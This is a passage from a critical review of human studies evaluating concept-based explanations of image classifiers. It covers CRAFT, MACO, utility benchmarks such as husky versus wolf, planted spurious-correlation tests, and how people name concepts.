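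Scale made little difference to how well people predicted a unit's response. With real photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and no network was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. Synthetic pictures were always less helpful than photographs. They helped much more with a ResNet50 trained to resist tiny adversarial changes than with an ordinary one, but photographs were still clearly better.

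The 80% applies only to query images from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same references but less extreme query images, beginning at the 99th percentile of activation. In a collection of a million images, about 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than an image at that percentile. Accuracy with real photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to 50%. The researchers tested only real photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy dropped further. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy to interpret with less extreme images.

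The task could be unfair if the less extreme images activate a unit for different reasons than the most extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form one smooth peak, with no separate cluster at the top. But a unit can respond to different things at different strengths without producing separate peaks. The DINOv3 concept that showed tennis balls at its highest activations and court-like surfaces at lower ones may be an example. Even if this is common, the task is still fair to someone who wants to know how a unit behaves in general, because that person also needs to know what activates it less strongly.

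The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues left open how often a unit's strongest images mislead people. These results suggest that the problem matters in practice, because people who saw the strongest images had trouble with photographs that activated the unit only slightly less. A person who names a unit after its top nine photographs may therefore choose a name that fits those nine but not most of the images that activate the unit.

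### From units to directions

All three experiments tested single units, whereas a CRAFT concept is a direction that usually mixes several units. Zimmermann and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that they assume features correspond to single units. They take people beating chance as a sign that this approach isn't entirely misguided, but they don't rule out that networks spread features over many units.

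For directions, the closest test is the user study by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants matched 74.4% of image regions to the right concept for a ResNet50. This can't be compared with the 80% for single units, because the tasks and the odds of guessing correctly differ. A fair comparison would use units and directions from the same layer, with the same number of reference pictures for each.

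The test would also need to prevent people from choosing correctly just by recognizing the general subject of the images. Suppose a unit's reference images all show dogs, and the participant must choose between a query image of a dog and one of a bridge. A participant who notices only that the references show dogs will choose correctly, whether the unit responds to floppy ears, brown fur or dogs in general. A direction that blends all three would seem as easy to interpret as a unit that responds specifically to ears. If both query images showed dogs, one with floppy ears and one with pointed ears, the participant would need a more exact idea of what the unit responds to.

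Testing a sparse autoencoder's directions this way would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing the 16,000 concepts that *Archetypal SAE* found in DINOv2 would cost about $57,000. Researchers might have to repeat much of the testing after each training run, since many of the directions can change.

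Zimmermann and colleagues published their data so that others could develop an automated measure of how easily people interpret a unit. They tested two simple predictors, how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit is active, but neither reliably predicted people's scores. Other researchers have automated the interpretation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes software that uses language models to explain units and sparse autoencoder features and to evaluate the explanations. Such an evaluation could have the same weakness as the human task. If the software tests an explanation only on images that produce extreme activations, a high score doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other images.

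### MACO's human study

In the MACO paper, Fel and colleagues adapted the task with the covered patches to test whether their synthetic pictures help people more than the 2017 method's do. They recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw pictures made with the 2017 method, another saw MACO pictures with the transparency map, a third saw MACO pictures without it, and the fourth saw no pictures.

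The units came from the output layers of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer) and stood for 19 classes, such as broccoli and cowboy boot. Every participant judged all 19 classes for all three networks, which made 57 trials. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. Participants also saw four synthetic pictures of the class, except in the no-picture group.

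Fel and colleagues first ran a pilot with 42 people, in which they placed the patches as in the 2021 study. Participants who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time. The patch that lowered the activation least was often on the background, so anyone could succeed by keeping the main object visible. In the 2021 study, people without pictures were right only 60% of the time, probably because inner units often respond to something other than the main object. If everyone in the pilot had seen pictures, a score of 85% would have seemed to show that the pictures helped a great deal.

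For the main study, Fel and colleagues made the pairs harder. They still placed one patch where it lowered the activation most, but the other now covered an object of a different class or another part of the same object.

The results are differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60% accuracy means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, in this case from 1.5 to 3, which corresponds to 75% accuracy. The last column of the table shows what each gain would mean if people without pictures scored 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

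| Pictures | Gain in log-odds over no pictures | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26, not significant | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency map | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency map | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the no-picture group (p < 0.0001) and the older-picture group (p = 0.005 with the map, p < 0.0001 without it). The 0.26 for the older method follows from the other reported differences. Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper models. This is too strong, because a gain that isn't significant can still be real. In the 2021 study, the same method raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, a log-odds gain of about 0.30, which is close to 0.26. Together, the two studies suggest that the older pictures help a little and MACO's help more.

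The transparency map, meant partly to prevent confirmation bias, did not improve people's predictions. The group without the map scored higher, but the difference was not significant.

The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks. The data don't show whether MACO helped more with some networks than others. Fel and colleagues compared a statistical model that allowed for such differences with one that didn't. After they adjusted for the extra complexity of the first, the two fitted about equally well, and they chose the simpler one.

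The researchers excluded 17 of the 191 participants, leaving 174, because they scored significantly below chance, with 21 or fewer correct answers in 57 trials. If all 191 people had guessed, only about six would have scored so low, so most of the 17 were probably not guessing. They may have misunderstood the question and chosen the image that the network favoured less, in which case it was right to exclude them. But a person whom the pictures misled would also score below chance, and excluding such people would make the pictures seem more helpful than they were. Misunderstanding is more likely, since the pictures would have to mislead the same person about most of the 19 classes. The paper doesn't give the number of exclusions in each group, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

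A larger limitation is that all the units stood for classes with ordinary names. Someone who recognises broccoli in a MACO picture only has to keep the broccoli visible. The no-picture group had to work out from the photographs alone which class the unit responded to, so part of MACO's gain may come from revealing the class. A group that saw the word "broccoli" and no pictures might have done just as well. No group saw real photographs of the class in place of MACO pictures, although earlier studies had found photographs at least as helpful as synthetic pictures.

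The study doesn't test whether MACO reduces confirmation bias in people who interpret CRAFT concepts, because a CRAFT concept has no official name to recognise and participants never had to propose a name and then reconsider it. The results do show that MACO pictures contain information about a class that people can use. People would need such information to correct a wrong name by looking at a picture.

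### CRAFT's tests of sub-concepts

The CRAFT paper includes two smaller experiments on whether splitting a concept at an earlier layer makes it easier to understand. Fel and colleagues recruited 73 unpaid volunteers. Of these, 36 were machine learning experts who had responded to an announcement at the researchers' own laboratory or company, and the other 37 had no expertise.

In the odd-one-out test, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept from the rest. Each person completed 15 trials with original concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

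In the other test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and the larger concept it came from, and chose which of two groups of crops suited the crop better. They made 15 such choices. If they had no preference, they would choose the sub-concept half the time.

| Result | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd one out, original concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the odd one out, sub-concepts | 74.81% (p = 0.18) | 67.03% (p = 0.043) |
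| Chose the sub-concept's group | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 74.95% (p < 0.001) |

The p-values in the middle row give the probability of a difference at least this large between original concepts and sub-concepts if splitting had no effect. Both groups found the odd one out far more often than they would have by guessing, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. The evidence that splitting improved them is weak, because the improvement was not significant for experts and would no longer be significant for non-experts after a standard correction for testing two groups. The improvements were similar in size (4.6 and 6.0 percentage points), so there is little reason to think splitting helps only non-experts.

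An odd-one-out score also depends on the crop that doesn't belong. A crop of sky is easier to spot among four parachute harnesses than a crop of rope, even if the harnesses are equally alike in both trials. If the odd crops in the sub-concept trials happened to stand out more, the score would rise without any improvement in coherence.

The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer, but almost any sensible way of dividing a group would probably produce one. If a concept containing canopies and harnesses is split into the two, a crop of a canopy will seem to belong with the other canopies. Sorting the same crops by colour might produce a similar preference, even if the network didn't separate them that way. Fel and colleagues could have tested this by comparing CRAFT's split with one based only on how the crops look.

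### Why a coherent group can still be misread

A group of crops is coherent if people can see that the crops belong together. People can agree that they do and still be wrong about what the crops have in common.

Suppose a concept responds to any padded fabric, but its strongest crops all show skiers' trousers in snow. One reader calls it "padded fabric", another "ski pants" and a third "snow". The table shows how each reader would do on four questions. The third question uses two copies of one photograph, and the others use separate images.

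| Question | "Padded fabric" | "Ski pants" | "Snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which activates the concept more, a skier in padded trousers or a fish? | Right | Right | Right |
| Which is the odd one out, among four crops of skiers' trousers and a shovel blade? | Right | Right | Right |
| Which activates it more, the skier with the trousers covered or with the snow covered? | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Which activates it more, a sleeping bag indoors or thin racing trousers on snow? | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

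The first question resembles the experiments with two photographs, and the second resembles CRAFT's odd-one-out test. All three readers answer both correctly, so a perfect score on either wouldn't show which name is right. Covering part of the image rules out "snow" because it separates two things that usually appear together, but it can't rule out "ski pants" because the trousers in the photograph are both ski pants and padded fabric.

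Only the last question separates the right name from all the wrong ones, because someone chose its images with particular names in mind. The studies of single units chose their query images by activation, and CRAFT's tests used crops that the method had already grouped. Neither procedure is likely to include an image that distinguishes the names, such as the sleeping bag.

Splitting a concept into sub-concepts could make a wrong name harder to notice. If the original crops included one tent among the trousers, a careful reader might wonder whether "ski pants" was too narrow. A sub-concept that contained only trousers would be more coherent and easier to name, but without the tent, the reader would have less reason to doubt the name.

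## Whether concept explanations help people find out what a model does

Someone who can predict a single unit may still not know how the whole network reaches its decisions, which an engineer looking for faults needs to understand. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark to measure this understanding in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People study a few images, each with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predict the network's decisions on new images without explanations. If the explanations have taught them the network's rule, they should do better than people who studied only the images and predictions.

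### The benchmark

The benchmark has three tasks, each with two classes.

- Husky or wolf. Biased training photographs led the network to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. People have to discover this.
- Leaves. The network separates two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by leaf shape. It seems to use the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Foxes. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and people have to work out when.

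Each participant completed three sessions. In each, they studied five images and then predicted the network's answer for seven new ones. They could look back at the study images, so the test depended little on memory.

Colin and colleagues removed the explanations during the test because an explanation can give away the answer. Otherwise, a method that put a red frame around every image the network classified as a wolf would earn a perfect score without teaching anyone why the network chose "wolf". They also chose the animal images so that the network was wrong on half of them, which meant that someone who just named the animal would predict the network's answer only half the time.

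They collected data from 1,150 people online, and the three main analyses used the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz and attention checks. The result for each method is a Utility score:

Utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them.

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

### CRAFT's scores

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues added three kinds of concept explanation to the benchmark: CRAFT, CRAFT without its heatmaps, and ACE, which clusters image segments. The table compares them with the best attribution method for each task and with an uninformative heatmap.

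| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The score of 1.53 is the average accuracy of people who studied with CRAFT divided by the average accuracy of people without explanations. In the three sessions, people who studied with CRAFT correctly predicted the husky and wolf network's output 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time, an average of 94.5%. People without explanations scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%.

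This is a large improvement, and both the concepts and the heatmaps seem to contribute. Grad-CAM, the best attribution method on this task, gave an average accuracy of 82.5% with heatmaps alone. CRAFT's concepts gave 84.8% without heatmaps and 94.5% with them. Heatmaps are especially useful here because they show location, and part of the fault is that the network relies on the ground instead of the animal.

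On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best attribution method could easily be due to chance. Its average accuracy was 86.1%, against 85.0% for SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps from noisy copies of an image. About 30 people in each group answered 21 questions each. Even if all the answers were independent, the difference between two groups of this size would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

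The ratio also has a different maximum on each task. People without explanations scored 61.6% on huskies and wolves and 75.2% on leaves, so perfect accuracy would give ratios of 1.62 and 1.33. CRAFT closed about 86% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy on huskies and wolves, and about 44% on leaves.

### The groups behind the scores

Fel and colleagues report these numbers of participants after screening:

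| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heatmaps | ACE | Sum | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 32 | 22 | 22 | 76 | 84 |
| Leaves | 32 | 31 | 24 | 87 | 87 |
| Foxes | 22 | 26 | 31 | 79 | 79 |

The husky and wolf groups add up to eight fewer than the stated total. One of the 22s may be a misprint for 30, which would make the numbers agree. The discrepancy doesn't change the accuracy scores, but it makes the precision of at least one of them uncertain.

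A more important limitation is that Fel and colleagues did not recruit a new group without explanations. Their scores for the baseline, the uninformative heatmap and all six attribution methods match those of Colin and colleagues in every session. Fel and colleagues therefore recruited the concept groups separately, under somewhat different rules. For example, the threshold for previously completed online tasks was 5,000 instead of 10,000. The old and new groups may differ by more than chance because participants were not randomly assigned between them. Differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a 33-percentage-point gap on huskies and wolves, but they could easily explain a one-point gap on leaves.

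### What a correct prediction proves

Colin and colleagues argue that their benchmark avoids confirmation bias, because liking an explanation doesn't make a person better at predicting the network's output. This is an advantage over asking people whether an explanation seems convincing. A reader who wrongly believes that the husky and wolf network relies on ears will make wrong predictions, however confident they are.

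But like the forced-choice tests of single units, the benchmark can't detect a wrong name that leads to the right predictions. Suppose the network responds to any pale ground, but a reader thinks it responds to snow. Only a photograph such as a husky on sand would reveal the mistake. CRAFT's 94.5% therefore shows that people learned a rule that worked on similar photographs, but they may not have identified exactly what the network uses.

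### Explanations with no information about the network

One group in the benchmark saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and were calculated without using the network. Colin and colleagues included this group because any explanation might make people pay more attention, in which case even a useless heatmap would raise their scores.

The wrong explanations used as a control didn't help, with Utility scores of 0.95 for huskies and wolves, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these differences are small, and people did slightly better on leaves with the wrong explanation. The control does show that extra attention can't account for CRAFT's large gain on huskies and wolves.

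This control is less exact for CRAFT than for attribution methods because CRAFT also shows groups of crops. Crops and heatmaps from a network with random weights would be a closer match. If people still improved with these, some of CRAFT's benefit would come from seeing more photographs of the two classes.

### Why the foxes remained difficult

No method improved people's predictions for the foxes. Colin and colleagues examined three possible reasons for the failure of attribution methods.

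They first checked whether the heatmaps were unfaithful, using a deletion test that removed pixels instead of concepts. Faithfulness did not explain the failure on foxes, and on the other two tasks the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. With only six methods, this is weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict, but it is a good reason not to substitute a faithfulness score for a test with people.

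Complexity did not explain the results either. Colin and colleagues estimated each heatmap's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful in the husky and wolf task, but complexity did not distinguish the fox task from the others.

The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes fitted the results best. Heatmaps helped least when these regions looked alike, as the ears of two foxes may. Colin and colleagues concluded that people may need to know what feature the model uses as well as where it is in the image. However, the comparison covers only three tasks, and the fox task differs from the other two in many ways.

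CRAFT offers a test of this idea, since it is meant to show the "what". It scored 0.87 on the foxes, so either its concepts did not show the details that mattered, or missing details were not the main problem. *Sparks of Explainability* also considers whether attribution methods are weak because the networks themselves do not reason enough like people. If a network separates foxes by a pattern that nobody would recognise, better pictures of the pattern may not help much.

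The concept explanations may even have made people worse at this task. Average accuracy was 59.9% without explanations, 52.2% with CRAFT and 47.0% with ACE. Crops of ears and fur may have encouraged people to identify the fox instead of predicting the network's answer. That would give about 50% accuracy, because the network was wrong on half the images. The reused baseline makes the size of any harm uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit.

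### VisionLogic and a second run of the benchmark

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, tested a new method on a version of the benchmark with 465 people. They object that earlier methods show which patterns accompany a prediction but don't check which part of the image activates the relevant unit.

VisionLogic ranks the units just before a classifier's output by how much each contributes to the predicted class, then selects them in that order until they are enough to reproduce the network's answer. For a typical image, this took one unit in a ResNet50 and three in a vision transformer. The method then blurs parts of the image to find a region that each selected unit depends on.

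Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 in a photograph of a wolf on snow, and VisionLogic counts it as active at 2 or above. Blurring the wolf only lowers the activation to 4.8, so the method rejects that region. Blurring the ground lowers it to 1, so the method accepts the ground and shows it to the reader. This test gives better evidence than an unchecked heatmap, but the reader still has to name the concept.

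The result also depends on the threshold, which VisionLogic sets at the lowest activation among the source images of that class for which it selected the unit. One unusual image with a low activation can lower the threshold, and the method may then have to blur a larger region before the unit counts as inactive.

Geng and colleagues kept the husky and fox tasks but replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. They report that the new method, VisionLogic, scored higher than both ACE and CRAFT on all three tasks, and that the differences were statistically significant for the huskies and the otters. On the fox task, they mark the baseline with no explanation as the best score, so VisionLogic apparently did not beat it.

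Their baselines differ greatly from the earlier ones:

| Group | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Utility of uninformative heatmaps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Utility of ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

People without explanations were right 85.7% of the time on the foxes, compared with 59.9% in the earlier study. The new task probably used different images or a different mix of correct and incorrect predictions, so Utility scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. The baseline for otters and beavers was 89.0%, so even perfect accuracy would give a Utility of only 1.12.

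The uninformative heatmaps produced nearly the same pattern as before, which makes it more plausible that they do slight harm on some tasks. ACE's advantage on huskies and wolves almost disappeared, falling from 1.15 to 1.01. CRAFT and VisionLogic each outperformed rival concept methods in a study by its own developers. An independent study of all three, using the same images and new control groups, would provide stronger evidence.

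Concept explanations have also failed in a more controlled setting. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment by Sixt and colleagues that used synthetic images, so the researchers knew which attributes biased the classifier. Concept-based explanations did not help people identify those attributes better than a baseline without explanations. Neither did counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the prediction.

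### When nobody knows what is wrong

The husky and wolf task has a single fault that affects many images, and participants know they are looking for a rule. An engineer inspecting a new network may not know whether it has a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults.

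They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The network could identify that class from the added signal without learning anything about bones or dogs.

To check whether a network had the fault, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the affected class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every class and signal.

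Adebayo and colleagues then tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to concepts a person chooses. On the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV detected that the faulty network relied on them. It did not reliably detect the blur, even when they tested for it.

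Tests of only the ordinary concepts found no statistically significant difference between the faulty and sound networks, so an engineer who tested only wrists and finger joints would have had no clear warning about the tag.

Methods that find concepts automatically could help, because nobody has to think of the tag beforehand. But Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation that ACE relies on and found that it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. The segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. At that rate, 50 images would give about 12 segments that isolate the tag. These might still form a cluster, but ACE's clean-up could discard it for being too small.

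Adebayo and colleagues did not test CRAFT, which uses rectangular crops that don't depend on segmentation, so a tag or a blurred background could appear in them intact. A reader would probably recognise a repeated tag, but blur would be easier to miss because someone looking at blurred crops of lawns is likely to call the concept "grass".

### Warned and unwarned readers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Just over a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

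| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The faulty network's median rating was below the middle of the scale only among people who had both a warning and TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the signal.

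The medians suggest a slightly more favourable interpretation. Without a warning, TCAV users rated the faulty network one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. With a warning, TCAV users again rated the faulty network one point lower, but both ratings were lower than without the warning. The warning may have made TCAV users more suspicious of every network rather than better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and a rating of 3 would not stop people from using a faulty classifier.

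*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about a fault, but not that a person would notice it, especially without a sound network for comparison.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

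People may also use explanations to decide whether to accept a particular answer. In *HIVE*, nearly 1,000 people evaluated four explanation methods. Grad-CAM produces heatmaps, BagNet classifies images from small patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with learned examples called prototypes. Even with the explanations, people could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, which fits their tendency to believe the network either way.

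*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, which can vary greatly from person to person. It adds that HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, although many prototype classifiers don't work that way. Hiding the values could have made errors harder to spot, since a weak match with every prototype might indicate that the prediction is unreliable. The objection mainly concerns ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so it doesn't explain why Grad-CAM and BagNet had the same problem.

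HIVE did not test CRAFT, but CRAFT could make wrong predictions look reasonable because each concept bank covers a single class. The explanation of the astronaut's "shovel" label, for example, contains only shovel concepts. Readers would be more likely to question the label if they also saw concepts from the network's second-ranked class.

### Explanations compared with direct tests

Some critics of interpretability research doubt that pictures of features, though attractive, have much practical use. They argue that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain behaviour they have already discovered by other means, and that engineers can often reach practical goals more easily without looking inside the network.

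This criticism is persuasive when a particular fault is suspected. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their planted faults by adding a tag to an image and checking whether the prediction changed, which didn't require explaining the network's internal activity. Similarly, an engineer who suspects that a wolf detector relies on snow can test it on images of huskies on snow and wolves on grass. This test would directly measure the behaviour that matters, and its result would be easier to interpret than a concept's pictures.

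But a direct test requires an idea of what to change. Concept extraction can supply one, as when ACE rated players' jerseys as more important than the ball for "basketball". It should be judged by whether it supplies better ideas than looking through the network's mistakes. In the utility benchmark, the comparison group could study only 15 images and their predictions and could not alter the images. A tougher comparison would give two groups of engineers equal time with a faulty network and count the faults each group found. One group would use CRAFT, and the other would use an image editor and the images the network had misclassified.

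## Putting a name to a concept

When engineers use a concept to decide which photographs to collect or test, they rely on its name, so a wrong name can lead them to the wrong photographs. People can agree on a wrong name, and naming software can choose one too.

### From crops to a label

Fel and colleagues thought one of CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" looked like jeans. Suppose the ten image crops that activate it most strongly all show the legs of someone in blue denim standing among felled trees. To name the concept, a reader has to choose one part of the crops, decide which property of that part matters, and choose how general the word should be. "Jeans" names an object, but the name of a texture, a colour or a setting would fit all ten crops just as well. The names differ only in which other images should activate the concept.

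| Name | Black jeans on a hanger | Blue denim jacket | Blue tarpaulin | Bare legs in a forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jeans" (object) | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Denim" (texture) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Blue cloth" (colour) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Legs outdoors" (setting) | No | No | No | Yes |

A reader of CRAFT's crops may never see a tarpaulin or a jacket on its own, because all the crops come from photographs that the network classified as chain saws, and few of those contain either. A name that seems exact within one class can therefore be much too narrow for the direction it describes.

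Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid this restriction by building a classifier that calculates its answers from concepts shared across all classes, which come from a sparse autoencoder inside the network. When the classifier mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball, a concept the researchers call "jersey" contributed to both scores, and the images that activated it most strongly came from both sports. They also applied CRAFT to the same photograph with a different network. CRAFT found what looked like a floor concept for each sport, but a reader could not tell whether the two were the same.

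Other concepts have no convenient name. In a survey for *FaCT*, the researchers told participants that a concept can be visually clear even if it is hard to name. One early-layer concept in *FaCT* responds to curves that face upwards. A reader who has to describe such a concept in one or two words may name an object that happens to contain the curve, such as a bowl.

### Concepts that respond to unrelated things

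Some units and directions are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that people see as unrelated. For example, Görgün and colleagues found a ResNet50 channel that responds to both a burrito and a dog's body. One proposed explanation is that a network has more things to represent than it has units, so it reuses units for things that rarely appear together. An extraction method can also combine unrelated things in one direction if it uses too few directions.

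The crops that activate a concept most strongly may not show everything it responds to. Suppose 1,000 crops activate a concept. It responds to trousers in 100 of them, with activations between 8 and 10, and to tents in the other 900, with activations between 3 and 7. The top ten crops all show trousers, but the name "trousers" is right for only a tenth of the crops that activate the concept.

A small sample of crops can miss a concept's second meaning even when both meanings activate the concept equally strongly. If 10% of the strongly activating crops show tents, ten crops drawn at random from them have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of including no tent.

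Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a more extreme case in the early layers of two networks, where a few concepts were active on every sample. Removing them sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activations, which the autoencoder needs to rebuild any image. Even a concept that is always active has ten images that activate it most strongly, and if those happened to show grass, a reader would have no reason to doubt the name "grass".

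Looking at more images from the same source doesn't always solve the problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied units in a language model by reading the sentences that activated them most strongly. A unit could seem to represent one simple idea in one dataset and a different one in another. They found the same effect for combinations of units, which are closer to CRAFT's concepts. They attribute it partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences.

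This result concerns language, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the labels of many units in a vision network also changed with the dataset. In both studies, a person who used only one dataset would have seen a consistent pattern and had little reason to look further.

### How similar are people's descriptions?

If a concept's pictures have one obvious meaning, different people should describe them in similar words. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) measured this with 58 participants and five ImageNet classes, comparing their own method, ConEx, with ACE and MCD.

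As in Grobrügge and colleagues' study of HU-MCD, participants matched image regions to concepts and used one or two words to describe each concept they recognised. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors with GloVe, which places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of descriptions.

| Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts recognised | Similarity for the same concept | Similarity for different concepts | Difference |
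|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The difference in the last column is more informative than either similarity alone, because descriptions of two concepts from one class often concern the same animal or machine and so will be somewhat alike. For ACE and MCD, two people's descriptions of the same concept were only slightly more alike than descriptions of different concepts. ConEx did clearly better, with a statistically significant advantage over both methods on both similarity scores.

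These scores probably overstate how well people agreed across all the concepts, because participants described only the ones they recognised, which for ACE left out about half. GloVe also measures how related two words are, not whether they name the same concept. "Ski" and "snow" often appear together in text, so GloVe probably scores them as fairly similar, but an engineer would need to know which of them the network uses.

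ConEx's higher agreement may also come from starting with names for concepts. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "black nose" for a golden retriever. An image model called GroundedSAM then searches the photographs for segments that match each phrase, and ConEx calculates a concept vector from the network's activations for those segments. If participants saw segments that GroundedSAM had found by searching for "yellow beak", many would write "beak" whether or not the network used beaks.

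Elisha and colleagues check the vectors against their names by measuring the cosine similarity between each vector and the network's activations on new segments that contain the named attribute. On a ResNet50, the average similarity was 0.68 for ConEx and 0.53 for ACE. But this check doesn't include segments that fit a broader name and not the chosen one. A vector for padded fabric could score well on new segments of ski pants, and a researcher who had called it "ski pants" would take the score as support for that name.

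### How clear concepts seem with and without maps

The survey for *FaCT* asked people to rate concepts instead of naming them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues recruited 38 volunteers and randomly chose 100 early and 100 late concepts from a DenseNet-121. They showed each concept through its ten strongest images, and participants rated how interpretable and consistent it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each concept had two versions, one with a map of the pixels that contributed to its activation and one without, and no participant saw both. The survey also included 60 single channels from the original network for comparison.

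People found the FaCT concepts much more interpretable than the channels. Maps raised the ratings further on average, especially for early concepts, where the increase was about 0.5 points. The largest increases were for simple visual patterns, including 3 points for a background concept and 2.5 for the upward-facing curves. This is plausible, since people shown ten photographs tend to look for a shared object and may overlook a shared background until a map marks it.

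A map can also rule out a name. The survey's introduction gave the example of images that all contain something black. The map shows that only part of each black area activates the concept, so "black" no longer seems a reasonable interpretation.

However, the average increase may be exaggerated because the researchers' plot includes only concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less when people saw no map. With 38 people in ten groups, about four people rated each version, so some concepts would have fallen below 2.5 by chance. Suppose every concept's true rating is 3 and the average of four ratings typically varies by 0.5 points. The concepts at or below 2.5 would average about 2.2 without maps. A new group shown the maps would rate the same concepts at about 3, an apparent gain of 0.8, even if the maps had no effect. Comparing all 200 concepts would avoid this problem.

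The ratings also don't show whether people understood the same thing, since two participants could both give a concept a 5 with one thinking of trousers and the other of snow. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the ratings of late concepts with an automatic score that uses another network, DINOv2, to measure how similar the highlighted parts of the images are. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 people and above 0.7 for 20 of them. People therefore seem to rate a concept as interpretable largely when its highlighted parts look alike.

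### Why agreement is not accuracy

If one reader names a concept "trousers" and another names it "snow", at least one of them has misunderstood it or described only part of it. Agreement between readers is weaker evidence that a name is right, because they may agree for reasons unrelated to the network. They know the same objects, speak the same language and often see the same class name above the pictures.

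Suppose 80% of readers would name a set of crops "ski pants" whether the concept were ski pants or any padded fabric. Two readers would give the same name at least 64% of the time in either case. Asking another hundred readers would measure the 80% more precisely but would not help anyone choose between the two names. Chapman and Chapman's study of figure drawings showed that people can share this kind of error.

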